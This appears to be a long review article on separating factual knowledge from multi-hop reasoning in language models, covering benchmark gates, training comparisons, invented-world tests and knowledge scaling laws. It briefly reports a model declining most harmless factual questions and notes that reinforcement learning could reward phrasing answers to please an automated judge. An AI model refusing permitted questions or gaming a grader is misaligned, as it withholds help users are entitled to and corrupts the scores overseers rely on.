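The main benchmark has 390 questions, each with four wordings, built from 79 dated historical events. A question's depth is the number of facts it needs, which ranges from 2 to 11. The two-fact questions ask which of two events came first, such as the invention of the telephone or the first powered flight. The deeper questions ask the model to rank events by date, find one that happened after a reference event, or find one that falls between two others. The two-fact questions name both events, so they have no bridge entity. They test whether a model can compare two dates, not whether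 it can use one answer to look up the next.

The atomic gate removed 15% to 44% of the questions that had passed the sub-question gate, according to the main text (an appendix gives 14% to 48%). So an ordinary gap measurement would include many questions involving facts that the model can't reliably produce. The effect on the failure rate was smaller, with the sub-question gate alone raising it by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model. In these models, lucky answers evidently explain some of the usual gap but not most of it.

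Yu and colleagues then split the difference between two training recipes, R and R′, into three parts, which they call channels:

Δ atom = fact stability of R − fact stability of R′

Δ comp = residual failure of R − residual failure of R′

Δ depth = critical depth of R − critical depth of R′

Fact stability is the share of single-fact answers that are correct across rewordings. Critical depth is the depth at which residual failure first exceeds 50%, estimated by drawing a straight line between the measured depths. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fails on 12.0% of two-fact questions (depth 2) and 69.8% of questions at depth 4, so the line crosses 50% at a depth of about 3.3. The protocol requires the two recipes to have fact stability within 2 points of each other, so that a difference in residual failure can't easily come from one model knowing more.

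### Three models with similar knowledge

The study's main result compares three models that know about the same share of the facts. Fact stability was 87.7% for Qwen3-8B, 89.9% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 88.0% for DeepHermes-3, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that learned to reason by imitating traces. On the two-fact questions, their residual failure was 0%, 12.0% and 47.4%. (The first two models are 2.2 points apart in stability, slightly over the study's own limit.)

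These percentages come from very few questions. Of the 30 two-fact questions, 17 passed both gates for Qwen3-8B, 25 for Qwen2.5 and 19 for DeepHermes. The models failed 0, 3 and 9 of these, respectively. The 95% intervals for the failure rates run from 0% to about 20% for Qwen3-8B, 3% to 31% for Qwen2.5 and 24% to 71% for DeepHermes. The difference between the two Qwen models could easily be chance. DeepHermes looks worse than both, and its 9 failures out of 19 are about what random guessing would produce on questions with two options.

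The study's appendices include larger sets, which deserve more weight than the headline figures:

| Residual failures | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepHermes-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fact date questions | 0 of 17 | 3 of 25 | 9 of 19 |
| Short chains on widely known facts | 0 of 360 | 39 of 360 | 59 of 360 |
| Mixed science and history | 21 of 100 | 26 of 98 | 21 of 88 |

For the short chains, the team used only facts that Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B all knew reliably. This is similar to the comparison on common questions that Yang, Kassner and colleagues recommend. With 360 questions per model, Qwen3-8B's lead is beyond doubt, but its lead over DeepHermes is 16 points, not 47. On the mixed set, its lead over DeepHermes is 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

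The explanation for the difference is also doubtful. Yu and colleagues present Qwen3-8B as a model trained by reinforcement learning on checkable answers and DeepHermes as one that only imitated reasoning traces. But Qwen3-8B also learned largely by imitation, from Alibaba's larger flagship models. The two models had different base models and training data as well. The comparison is also little evidence about the effect of size, since all six models in the main evaluation have between 7 and 13 billion parameters.

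### What the gates leave out

Requiring every fact to be stable shrinks the sample quickly as chains get longer. If a model reliably knows each fact with probability 0.88, and the facts are independent, it knows both facts in 77% of two-fact questions but all eight in only 36% of eight-fact questions. The actual loss was greater. Of the 120 questions in the benchmark's deepest group, 37 (31%) passed for Qwen2.5 and 11 (9%) for Qwen3-8B.

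The questions that pass involve facts that the model knows unusually well. When the team tried events from November 2024 or later, fact stability fell to 33.1% for Qwen3-8B and 7.3% for Mistral, and no question passed. The protocol therefore can't measure chaining on recent or obscure facts, which datasets such as MINTQA focus on. If chaining is harder with poorly learned facts, the reported failure rates understate how often models fail on everyday questions.

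The gates also test more than knowledge. Base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, had fact stability below 15%, and Llama-3-8B scored 0.0%. Llama-3-8B probably knew some of these well-known dates but couldn't follow the required format, which puts the reasoning and the answer inside separate tags. The researchers instead treat the low scores as missing knowledge.

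Depth is a rough measure of difficulty. To compare question types, the team grouped seven-fact questions with four-fact ones, nine with six, and eleven with eight. Within the depth-4 group, Qwen3-8B failed on 38.5% of questions that asked what happened after a reference event and on 92.9% of ranking questions, where a single misplaced event makes the answer wrong. Across all question types, the critical depth was between 3 and 5 for the two Qwen models and below 3 for DeepHermes and Mistral. Because failure rates vary so much at the same depth, a different mix of question types could easily change these estimates.

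### When the model writes more before answering

In all the results so far, the models could write out some reasoning. The standard prompt asks for one to four sentences, with Qwen3's thinking mode switched off. The team then switched thinking on for Qwen3-8B and allowed up to about 16,000 tokens. Residual failure fell from 56.8% to 28.6% at depth 4, and from 92.3% to 23.1% at depth 8. (In another table, the depth-8 figure without thinking is 100%.) The team followed up 32 failures across the longer depths, and thinking fixed 23 of them.

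This comparison uses the same weights with thinking on and off, and the gain is too large to attribute to chance, even with such small samples. The model had also already shown that it knew the facts, which is evidence that *KG-o1* lacks. Fact stability fell from 87.7% to 82.3% with thinking on, so better knowledge of the single facts can't explain the improvement. The gain was uneven, though. With thinking on, residual failure was 4.0% on ranking questions but 53.1% on questions about what happened after a reference event.

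Prompting a model to reason step by step also helped. Residual failure at depth 4 fell from 69.8% to 39.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no thinking mode, while its fact stability dropped by 10 points. Its residual failure on two-fact questions barely changed (12.0% and 12.5%). Some of the benefit of thinking may therefore come from writing down each date and comparing them in order, which a non-reasoning model can do when prompted.

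Cutting the written reasoning lowered accuracy. The team gave Qwen2.5 the same 122 questions with three different prompts. All the questions had passed the atomic gate, meaning the model had already answered each of the underlying facts correctly. It got 26.2% right when asked for a few sentences of reasoning, 19.7% when asked for the answer alone, and 15.6% with a plain-text prompt. Much of the difference came from refusals. The model replied that it had insufficient evidence 3.3% of the time with the reasoning prompt and 45.9% with the plain-text prompt. Only 24 of the 122 questions got the same answer from all three prompts. These refusals count as composition failures, but they could equally reflect how readily the model commits to an answer.

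The 20-chain experiment had a similar problem on a smaller scale. Qwen3-1.7B's gap was 40% with one wording of the combined question and 30% with another.

### Reinforcement learning against imitation

To compare training methods fairly, Yu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same questions. Some copies learned to imitate the correct final answers or written reasoning followed by the answer. Others learned by reinforcement learning of the type used for DeepSeek-R1. These are the residual failure rates, in per cent:

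| Training | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 | Depth 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 69.8 | 78.9 | 81.1 |
| Imitating answers, depths 2 and 4 | 19.0 | 63.8 | – | – |
| Imitating reasoning, depths 2 and 4 | 23.5 | 76.9 | – | – |
| Reinforcement learning, depths 2 and 4 | 4.2 | 24.5 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, depths 2 to 6 | 4.0 | 24.1 | 52.4 | 76.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, depths 2 to 6, larger budget | 0.0 | 8.5 | 27.9 | 71.9 |
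| Reinforcement learning, depths 2 to 8, larger budget | 0.0 | 7.8 | 20.6 | 36.0 |

At depth 4, the failure rate was 52 points lower after reinforcement learning than after training to imitate reasoning, which did worse than no training. Fact stability changed by only a few points, so the models didn't improve by learning more dates. In *KG-o1*, however, fine-tuning on reasoning traces helped on all three outside datasets. Imitation evidently isn't always harmful, and its effect may depend on the traces and on how closely the test resembles the training questions.

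The size of the gains is in serious doubt because the models were probably trained on many of the questions they were later tested on. The training sets had 120, 210 and 300 questions, which are exactly the numbers in the benchmark at depths 2 and 4, at depths 2, 4 and 6, and at depths 2, 4, 6 and 8. Some of the improvement at those depths may therefore be memorised answers. The depths a model didn't train on provide a cleaner test, and the gains there were much smaller. After training on depths 2 and 4, the failure rate fell by 19 points at depth 6 and 7 points at depth 8.

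Memorisation doesn't easily explain why reinforcement learning beat imitation, because both groups saw the same questions, and copying the answers should have been the quickest way to memorise them. So the ranking of the methods is more believable than the size of the drop, though even the ranking is based on a few dozen questions per cell. A second table in the paper also gives different figures for what appears to be the same reinforcement-learning run at depths 2 to 6, including failure rates of 30.8% at depth 4 and 58.2% at depth 6.

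The team repeated the reinforcement learning on Llama3-8B-Instruct, which then had a residual failure rate of 17.9% at depth 4. They present this as a replication but report no result for the model before this training, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

These runs are also weaker evidence for long reasoning than they might seem, because the evaluation still asked for one to four sentences and cut off the output at 512 tokens. After being rewarded for correct answers, the model made better use of a short chain of thought, but it did not learn to think at length.

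### Correct answers marked wrong

Any error in scoring the combined question changes the measured gap. In *HopWeaver* (2025), a study of automatically written multi-hop questions, GPT-4o failed exact match on 49 out of 100 questions. The researchers read all 49 responses and found that 18 were correct answers in a different form, such as a full name where the reference had only a surname.

A language model can also be too strict as a judge. Yu and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to mark answers, and a team member checked 225 of its decisions by hand. Gemini accepted only 56% of the answers that the human considered correct, and 24% for Qwen2.5, the starting point of most of the training experiments. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so the error rate in the full results should be lower. But the reinforcement-learning reward used the same kind of matching as the evaluation,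 so a model could also gain by learning to phrase its answers in a way that the judge accepts. Imitating the reference answers should also have taught this phrasing, but it reduced failure by only 6 points at depth 4, so phrasing is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

The team also reviewed 251 apparent composition failures from the short chains and the mixed set. They attributed 70 (28%) to formatting or scoring and classified the other 181 as genuine. The true number is probably lower, judging by the examples they chose. One question asks what happened after Sputnik 1 but before the moon landing. Qwen3-8B answered with Yuri Gagarin's 1961 flight, which is correct, but the reference answer was the Cuban Missile Crisis. The judge therefore marked the model wrong, and the review classified its answer as a lost intermediate step. Another question asks for an event between the end of the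 First World War and the invention of the light bulb. Its reference answer is the French Revolution, which came before both.

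## Other ways to separate knowledge from reasoning

Asking about each fact separately only works for facts that a model can state when asked, and it leaves few of the longer questions to test. Since 2025, several teams have tried to separate knowledge from reasoning by replacing real names with invented ones, comparing quick answers with slow ones, scoring the written steps, or measuring activity inside the network. Each method has its uses, but none isolates how well a model chains facts it already knows.

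### Invented worlds

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question about people and places that don't exist. Memorised answers are a growing problem with real questions. For example, Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds* that Llama-3.3-70B reaches an F1 of over 26% on MuSiQue without any documents.

To avoid this, they built two matching sets of documents, one about the real world and one about an invented copy of it. The documents cover about 161,000 linked facts from Wikidata. In the invented copy, every named entity has a new name of the same kind, and every date is 39 years later. For example, the writer Robert Silverberg, born in Brooklyn on 15 January 1935, becomes Yardley Raleth Quor, born in Myrthwood on 15 January 1974. Related names change together, so if Toronto becomes Metrovale, the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. A language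 model wrote the invented version of each page first and then put the real names back. They used this order because the model could not add remembered facts about people who don't exist. The team deleted any invented page whose real subject the model could guess.

They then wrote 1,200 pairs of multi-hop questions with two to four hops. Both questions in a pair have the same structure and differ only in the names and dates. One real question asks in what year the screenwriter of *The City on the Edge of Forever* was nominated for the Hugo Award for Best Short Story. The bridge entity is Harlan Ellison, and the answer is 1971. The team's measure is:

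knowledge advantage gap = score on real questions − score on invented questions

These are the gaps in F1 points:

| Model | Closed-book | One search | Search between steps | Passages supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 21.4 | 25.4 | 16.2 | −2.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18.8 | 20.1 | 8.5 | −4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15.5 | 20.8 | 12.3 | −10.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 19.8 | 21.5 | 14.7 | −9.2 |

The models scored 17 to 22 closed-book on the real questions and less than 2 on the invented ones, so the gap is almost the same as the ordinary closed-book score. Gu and colleagues treat this gap as the contribution of memory, but a model also has to chain the facts it remembers. A model that knew every fact but could not combine them would have a gap of about zero, as would a model that knew nothing.

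Searching the documents once helped more with real questions than with invented ones, which widened the gap. Much of this difference arose because the search found more of the needed documents for real questions. For GPT-5-mini, the top five results included 56% of the needed documents for real questions and 45% for invented ones. The search tool used a language model to index the documents, and this model may have worked better with names that appeared in its training data. Searching again between reasoning steps narrowed the gap, but for the gpt-oss models this was partly because their scores on real questions fell, as they often failed to follow the prompt's format.

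When the models received the needed passages, they did better on the invented questions than on the real ones. The team attributes this to remembered facts, which can interfere with reading. Faults in the real questions may also contribute. One published example, about when the historian Jules Michelet began living in "Arathon", contains what looks like an invented name that the conversion missed.

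The invented questions with passages supplied are the most useful part of the study for the claim about size and thinking, because memory can't help and the score depends on finding and combining the supplied facts. gpt-oss-20b scored 76.7 and gpt-oss-120b scored 82.8, a gain of 6 points with about six times the parameters. The team didn't vary thinking on the questions, but they compared the Instruct and Thinking versions of Kimi-K2 on a different task, getting from one page to another by following links. The Thinking version succeeded slightly less often in all four conditions, by 1.2 to 4.0 points, which could be chance.

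A new pair of worlds costs about $370 in model fees, so another team could easily test small and large models on such questions with thinking on and off. But a model has no memories of an invented world, so the method can't test the other half of the problem, how well a model chains facts from memory, unless someone first trains it on the invented facts.

### Fast and slow answers

Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, use real questions and compare a model's quick answers with its slow ones. They gave 15 models the 14,042 multiple-choice questions of MMLU, a broad exam-style test. In fast mode, the model could output only a single letter. In slow mode, it reasoned in writing first. They define:

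knowledge = fast accuracy

reasoning gain = slow accuracy − fast accuracy

Slow reasoning corrects some wrong answers and spoils some right ones, which the team calls overthinking. The gain can therefore also be written as:

reasoning gain = (1 − fast accuracy) × correction rate − fast accuracy × overthinking rate

Qwen2.5-7B got 67.8% right in fast mode. In slow mode it corrected 36.5% of its wrong answers and spoiled 11.4% of its right ones, for a gain of about 4 points (0.322 × 0.365 − 0.678 × 0.114). These are the results for the Qwen models, in per cent:

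| Model | Fast accuracy | Slow accuracy | Gain (points) | Correction rate | Overthinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53.9 | 50.0 | −3.9 | 29.9 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.9 | 63.0 | 2.1 | 35.9 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 | 36.5 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.2 | 78.7 | 3.6 | 36.5 | 7.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.5 | 81.1 | 1.5 | 33.9 | 6.8 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 77.7 | 85.6 | 7.9 | 54.6 | 5.5 |

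From 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, fast accuracy rose by 25.6 points. The reasoning gain grew only up to 7 billion parameters and then shrank. Llama 3 models followed the same pattern, with gains of 0.1 points at 1 billion parameters, 5.4 at 8 billion and 1.3 at 70 billion. The team concludes that size improves knowledge more than reasoning, and that reasoning improves little beyond about 8 billion parameters. (The paper's concluding section has reasoning improving more, which contradicts its own figures.)

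The gain flattens partly because a larger model makes fewer errors in its fast answers and so has fewer to correct. If Qwen2.5-32B had started from the 7-billion-parameter model's fast accuracy, its correction and overthinking rates would have produced a gain of 6.3 points rather than 1.5. By that standard it is better at slow reasoning than the smaller model, mainly because it changes fewer right answers to wrong ones. The correction rates are less impressive than they look, because a model that guessed again at random on a four-option question would correct 25% of its errors.

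The gains also varied by field. Averaged over the 15 models, slow reasoning raised scores by 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered them by 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science. Yang, Gao and Wu suggest that in knowledge-heavy fields, reasoning can't supply a missing fact but can introduce mistakes.

However, 14 of the 15 models were ordinary models prompted to reason at length, and their answers averaged only 440 to 690 tokens. QwQ-32B-Preview, the one reasoning model, gained in 12 of the 13 fields, including 4.1 points in history and 10.5 in law. It also beat the same-sized Qwen2.5-32B by 4.5 points in slow mode. The harm in knowledge-heavy fields may therefore come mostly from prompting models to reason at length when they weren't trained to do so.

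The paper reports that QwQ gained 10.0 points from correction and lost 10.0 to overthinking, which would leave no net gain. The rates in the paper instead imply a gain of 12.2 points and a loss of 4.3, which match the reported net gain of 7.9. In the appendix with results by subject, the Qwen labels also seem to be shifted by one, so that the column headed "QwQ 32B" contains the results for Qwen2.5-32B.

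### Does a fast answer contain everything the model knows?

Equating fast accuracy with knowledge makes sense only if a model's quick answers reveal everything it knows. One of Yang, Gao and Wu's experiments suggests that they don't. When they added a false hint to the mathematics questions, such as "The correct answer seems to be B," fast accuracy fell by 19 to 45 points across the five Qwen2.5 sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model dropped from 50% to 5%. The hint didn't change the model's weights, but by the team's definition the model lost nine-tenths of its knowledge, and its "reasoning gain" more than doubled, from 26 to 57 points.

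Fast answers also miss facts when nobody is misleading the model. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on and off, mostly on questions that need a single fact. In one test they replaced its thinking with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% with thinking off to 26.2% with the filler on a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, another set of factual questions. The filler contains no facts or inferences, yet the fast-and-slow method would count the whole gain as reasoning. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) gained about a point on closed-book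 questions just by adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt.

A model may encode knowledge that it doesn't express even after many attempts. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, sampling 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions on matters such as spouses and record labels. The researchers trained a simple classifier on each model's internal activity to tell right answers from wrong ones. They measured knowledge as the share of right–wrong answer pairs in which a scoring method ranks the right answer higher. On this measure, the classifier found 40% more knowledge on average than any method based on the model's output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced that answer and the researchers had to add it by hand. Recognising an answer is easier than recalling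 it, so it's unclear how many of these facts thinking could recover.

Fast answers can also overstate knowledge. If a model immediately names Sibi Blažić as the wife of the actor who played Batman, it may have chained two facts inside the network, but the method counts the result as knowledge. The method would also count a calculation done inside the network as knowledge. Without the false hint, fast accuracy on the mathematics questions rose from 39% to 76% between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, and memorised facts are unlikely to explain all of that rise. The "knowledge" that grows with size probably includes some reasoning, and the "reasoning" that slow answers add includes some recall. The figures fairly describe what writing adds to an immediate answer, but they can't show whether size improves knowledge more than reasoning.

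### Scoring each written step

When a model reasons in writing, a researcher can also check the steps themselves. In *Knowledge or Reasoning?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) have GPT-4o split each trace into steps, which then get two scores. For the first, GPT-4o identifies the factual claim in a step, looks it up in medical textbooks and judges whether the two agree:

Knowledge Index = steps that agree with the textbooks / all steps

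For the second, a separate language model estimates the probability of the correct answer after each step. The team converts this into perplexity (PPL), which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between at each token. The score is the average fall in perplexity over the t steps:

Information Gain = [(PPL₀ − PPL₁) + (PPL₁ − PPL₂) + … + (PPLₜ₋₁ − PPLₜ)] / t

The scores can diverge, since a true but irrelevant statement raises the Knowledge Index without bringing the model closer to the answer. Correct facts also don't guarantee a correct answer. In one trace, the model got every medical fact right but recommended fluorometholone without considering ketotifen, which has fewer side effects.

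Information Gain is a poor measure for comparing long and short reasoning. Most of its terms cancel, leaving (PPL₀ − PPLₜ)/t, so the score depends only on the starting perplexity, the final perplexity and the number of steps. If perplexity falls from 9 to 1, a four-step trace scores 2.0 and an eight-step trace scores 1.0, although both end equally close to the answer. The team reports that fine-tuning on reasoning traces raised accuracy but lowered Information Gain by 38.9% on average (37.1% elsewhere in the paper), and says that it added redundant steps. Extra steps lower the score automatically, so the drop is weak evidence that the reasoning got worse.

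The team also compared two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models after the same medical fine-tuning. One was an ordinary base model, and the other had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces:

| Average over five medical tests | Base model | R1-distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.8% | 38.1% |
| Knowledge Index | 63.4 | 56.5 |
| Information Gain | 2.35 | 2.25 |

They conclude that reasoning learned from mathematics and code doesn't transfer well to medicine, where knowledge matters more. But their comparison of thinking and non-thinking models is confounded. The paper says the two share a backbone, while DeepSeek's release lists Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, as the starting point for the distilled model. That alone could explain the distilled model's weaker medical knowledge.

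The Knowledge Index doesn't measure how much a model has stored, either. Reinforcement learning raised the base model's index from 49.7 to 60.2, although the training only rewarded correct answers and included no textbook passages or worked reasoning. The team attributes the gain to the training steering the model away from lines of reasoning with false facts. If so, the index measures which facts a model writes down.

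It also can't detect facts that a trace leaves out. Hwang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding*, address this by having four strong language models list the facts each MMLU question requires. A judge then measures knowledge precision, the share of facts in the trace that are correct, and knowledge recall, the share of required facts that the trace includes.

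At 7 billion parameters, the R1-distilled Qwen model had a knowledge recall of 67.3%, against 90.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and its accuracy was 7.1 points lower. At 32 billion, the distilled model's recall was still slightly lower (89.2% against 91.7%), but its accuracy was 2.6 points higher. The larger distilled model's higher accuracy evidently didn't come from including more of the required facts. But none of the four models that wrote the lists of required facts was a reasoning model, so the lists may suit the ordinary models' way of solving a problem.

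### Signals inside the network

A model's written steps may not reflect what it computes, so some researchers look inside the network instead. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 24 benchmarks. They had labelled each benchmark in advance as mainly about knowledge or mainly about reasoning. They examined the internal activity of only three models, and only one of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on all 24 benchmarks.

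They recorded attention entropy and activation sparsity in each layer of that model as it read a question. Attention entropy measures how widely the model spreads its attention over the text, and activation sparsity is the share of internal values close to zero. Sparsity in the lower layers differed between benchmarks, but much of this difference depended on how the prompts ended. Adding "Answer:" to the end of every prompt changed the benchmarks' sparsity ranking considerably (its correlation with the original ranking was 0.37). With or without the added word, sparsity did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks (p = 0.21 and 0.19), so the team drew no conclusion from sparsity alone.

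Another measurement was more reliable. On four multiple-choice tests, the team trained a simple classifier to pick the right option from the model's internal state before it had written anything. For Qwen2.5-7B, the classifier beat always choosing the most common option by 69 points on SciQ and 22 on BioMixQA, which test scientific and biomedical facts, but only by 18 on LogiQA and 11 on MathQA, which test reasoning. For the Llama and OLMo models, it barely beat that baseline on the two reasoning tests. The classifier's advantage was still larger on the knowledge tests when the team swapped the prompts. This is consistent with models often recalling a fact before writing but working out the answer to a reasoning problem as they write. However, the answer to a reasoning problem might already be present in the internal state in a form that such a simple classifier can't detect.

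Wang, Wang and colleagues make no causal claim. To show that a layer retrieves facts, they would have had to alter its activity and check whether recall got worse. Yang, Gao and Wu go further, placing knowledge in the lower layers and reasoning in the higher ones. Their evidence is that activity on the question text is similar in fast and slow mode in the lower layers and differs in the higher ones. But the two modes use different instructions, which could cause that difference even if the reasoning were the same.

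The study's results on size come from ordinary benchmarks. Within model families, knowledge scores rose more steadily with size than reasoning scores did. Prompting for a chain of thought raised the reasoning score in 14 of the 16 models and the knowledge score in 9. This resembles the claimed pattern for size and thinking. However, larger models also differed in training data and design, and the split between knowledge and reasoning depends on how the team labelled the benchmarks.

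The study also shows a problem with multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. Replacing the right option with "none of the above" sharply reduced accuracy on SciQ in all six models tested, even with a chain of thought. A model may recognise the right option in a list without being able to produce it, and a multi-hop question requires the model to produce an answer at every step.

| Method | What it holds fixed | Access needed | Typical error |
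|---|---|---|---|
| Invented worlds | Question structure and document wording | Answers only | Mistakes failed chaining or poor search for missing knowledge |
| Fast and slow answers | Weights and questions | Answers, with a way to prevent written steps | Counts better recall as reasoning, and unwritten reasoning as knowledge |
| Scoring written steps | Question and reference answer or facts | Full traces; for Information Gain, also a second model's token probabilities | Penalises long traces and misses unwritten steps |
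| Internal signals | Weights and input text | Weights and internal activity | Mistakes differences in prompt format for differences in reasoning |

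## What more parameters do for stored knowledge

To measure how much knowledge extra parameters bring, a researcher can ask models of many sizes the same single-fact questions closed-book and plot accuracy against parameter count. The points usually fall near a straight line if the size axis is logarithmic, meaning that each step along it multiplies the size by the same factor. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, fitted such a line to 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

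accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(billions of parameters)

Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds 15.9 points:

| Parameters | Predicted accuracy | Gain over the row above | Gain per added billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 37.6% | – | – |
| 70 billion | 53.5% | 15.9 points | 0.25 points |
| 700 billion | 69.4% | 15.9 points | 0.025 points |

Whether this counts as diminishing returns depends on the unit. The gain per tenfold increase is constant, but the gain per added parameter is ten times smaller in the last row than in the one above. Adding 7 billion parameters to a 7-billion-parameter model raises its predicted accuracy by 4.8 points, while adding them to a 700-billion-parameter model raises it by 0.07. Anyone paying for the hardware could reasonably call that diminishing returns. But it isn't a plateau, because the line never flattens. (It does have to bend eventually,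 since it would pass 100% at nearly 60 trillion parameters.)

### Where the slope comes from

Li's test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty, from the capital of Norway to the country where Tadekho Hill is (Canada). Li tried to exclude answers that a model could work out by a rule rather than recall. To sort the questions, Li ran them through six "landmark" models, from a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to Kimi K2.5, with about a trillion, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose size Google hasn't published. Each question went into the tier of the weakest landmark that answered it correctly. Li discarded questions that a stronger landmark got wrong, and put those that no landmark could answer into the top tier.

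This design partly determines the result. Because of how Li assigned the questions, the smallest landmark should answer those in one of the seven tiers and Kimi K2.5 those in five. That is a difference of 57 points over 3.3 tenfold increases in size, or about 17 points per increase, which is close to the fitted slope of 15.9. The slope therefore describes this set of questions more than facts in general.

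The other models are more informative, because they come from many different developers and still lie close to the same line. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.91). Li first excluded models that refused too many questions or that later training had degraded, which makes the fit look somewhat better than it would otherwise.

The slope also varies with difficulty. A tenfold increase in size adds 30 points on the fourth tier, but only 2 on the hardest and 7 on the easiest, where most models already score above 98%. The overall slope Li found is the average across all seven tiers, so it would have been half as large with only easy questions and twice as large with only fourth-tier questions.

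Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that factual accuracy at a given size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. On GPQA Diamond, a test of scientific reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Small models can therefore catch up on general benchmarks without knowing as much. In *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, Willison (2026) noted that this 27-billion-parameter model came within a point of a DeepSeek model about 60 times its size. The index covers a mix of abilities, so this result is weak evidence that extra parameters have stopped adding facts.

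### The critique and the revision

The first version of Li's paper, in April 2026, attracted attention because Li also used the line in reverse, to estimate how many parameters an open model would need to match a closed model's accuracy. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 9.7 trillion. In *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Benjamin and Lawrence (2026) re-ran the code and found two serious problems with such estimates.

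One was the scoring. In that version, a wrong answer lost a point and a refusal did not, so a weak model that guessed a lot could end up with a negative score on a tier. According to Li's paper, these scores stayed negative, but the code raised them to zero. When Benjamin and Lawrence removed this floor, the average score of models below 1 billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while that of models above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The line relating score to model size became about twice as steep, so a high score implied a much smaller model than before.

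The other problem was faulty questions. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 of the 1,400 (9.4%), mostly because several researchers or places shared a name. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and only Greenland was marked correct, although Alaska and Antarctica each have one too. With both problems corrected, the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. They take the drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to be trusted for closed models, and they don't present the new estimate as the true size. But they confirmed that accuracy rises with the logarithm of size in every subset of open models they tried.

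Li accepted both points in a July revision, which drops the penalty for wrong answers and removes 89 questions. The new estimate for GPT-5.5 is 4.7 trillion parameters, with an interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Dropping the penalty removes the mismatch between paper and code, but the estimates still depend on the scoring rule. In Li's comparison of alternatives, the estimate for GPT-5.5 ranges from 1.0 to 4.9 trillion, and the slope ranges from 16 to 43 points per tenfold increase.

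There is one outside check. The testing company Artificial Analysis, in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reported that Elon Musk had given Grok 4's size as 3 trillion parameters. Li's estimate is 2.0 trillion, with an interval from 0.6 to 6.3 trillion. The interval includes Musk's figure, but it is so wide that this is only weak support for the estimate.

Scoring by accuracy alone also understates how much is stored in models that often decline to answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, against 72.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, while the older model declined 15%. Taken literally, Li's line would imply that Sonnet 4 is less than one-twentieth the size of its predecessor. All these curves describe what a model answers when asked, which can be less than it has stored.

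### Common and rare topics

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found a similar pattern without using models to choose the questions. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the OpenAlex catalogue, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated service looked up each reference, and the team scored it from 0 to 1 for accuracy and relevance. The first author co-founded the service, but the other four organised a separate check against human reviewers. The service agreed with the reviewers on 94% of ratings and never passed a reference they judged to be fake.

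The main analysis covers 16 dense models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. When the team averaged each model's scores over all the topics, a straight line against the logarithm of size had an R² of 0.794. They then added the number of works on each topic, as a rough measure of how often it appears in training data:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of works, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. For individual combinations of model and topic, R² is 0.60. Model size alone accounts for 42% of the variation, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. By this formula, having ten times as many works on a topic helps about as much as doubling the number of parameters.

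The formula gives these scores for three of the topics. The last column goes beyond the largest model in the fit:

| Topic (works in OpenAlex) | 7 billion | 70 billion | 700 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (8.6 million) | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.90 |
| Rural electrification (9,391) | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| School dropout prevention in rural areas (32) | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.43 |

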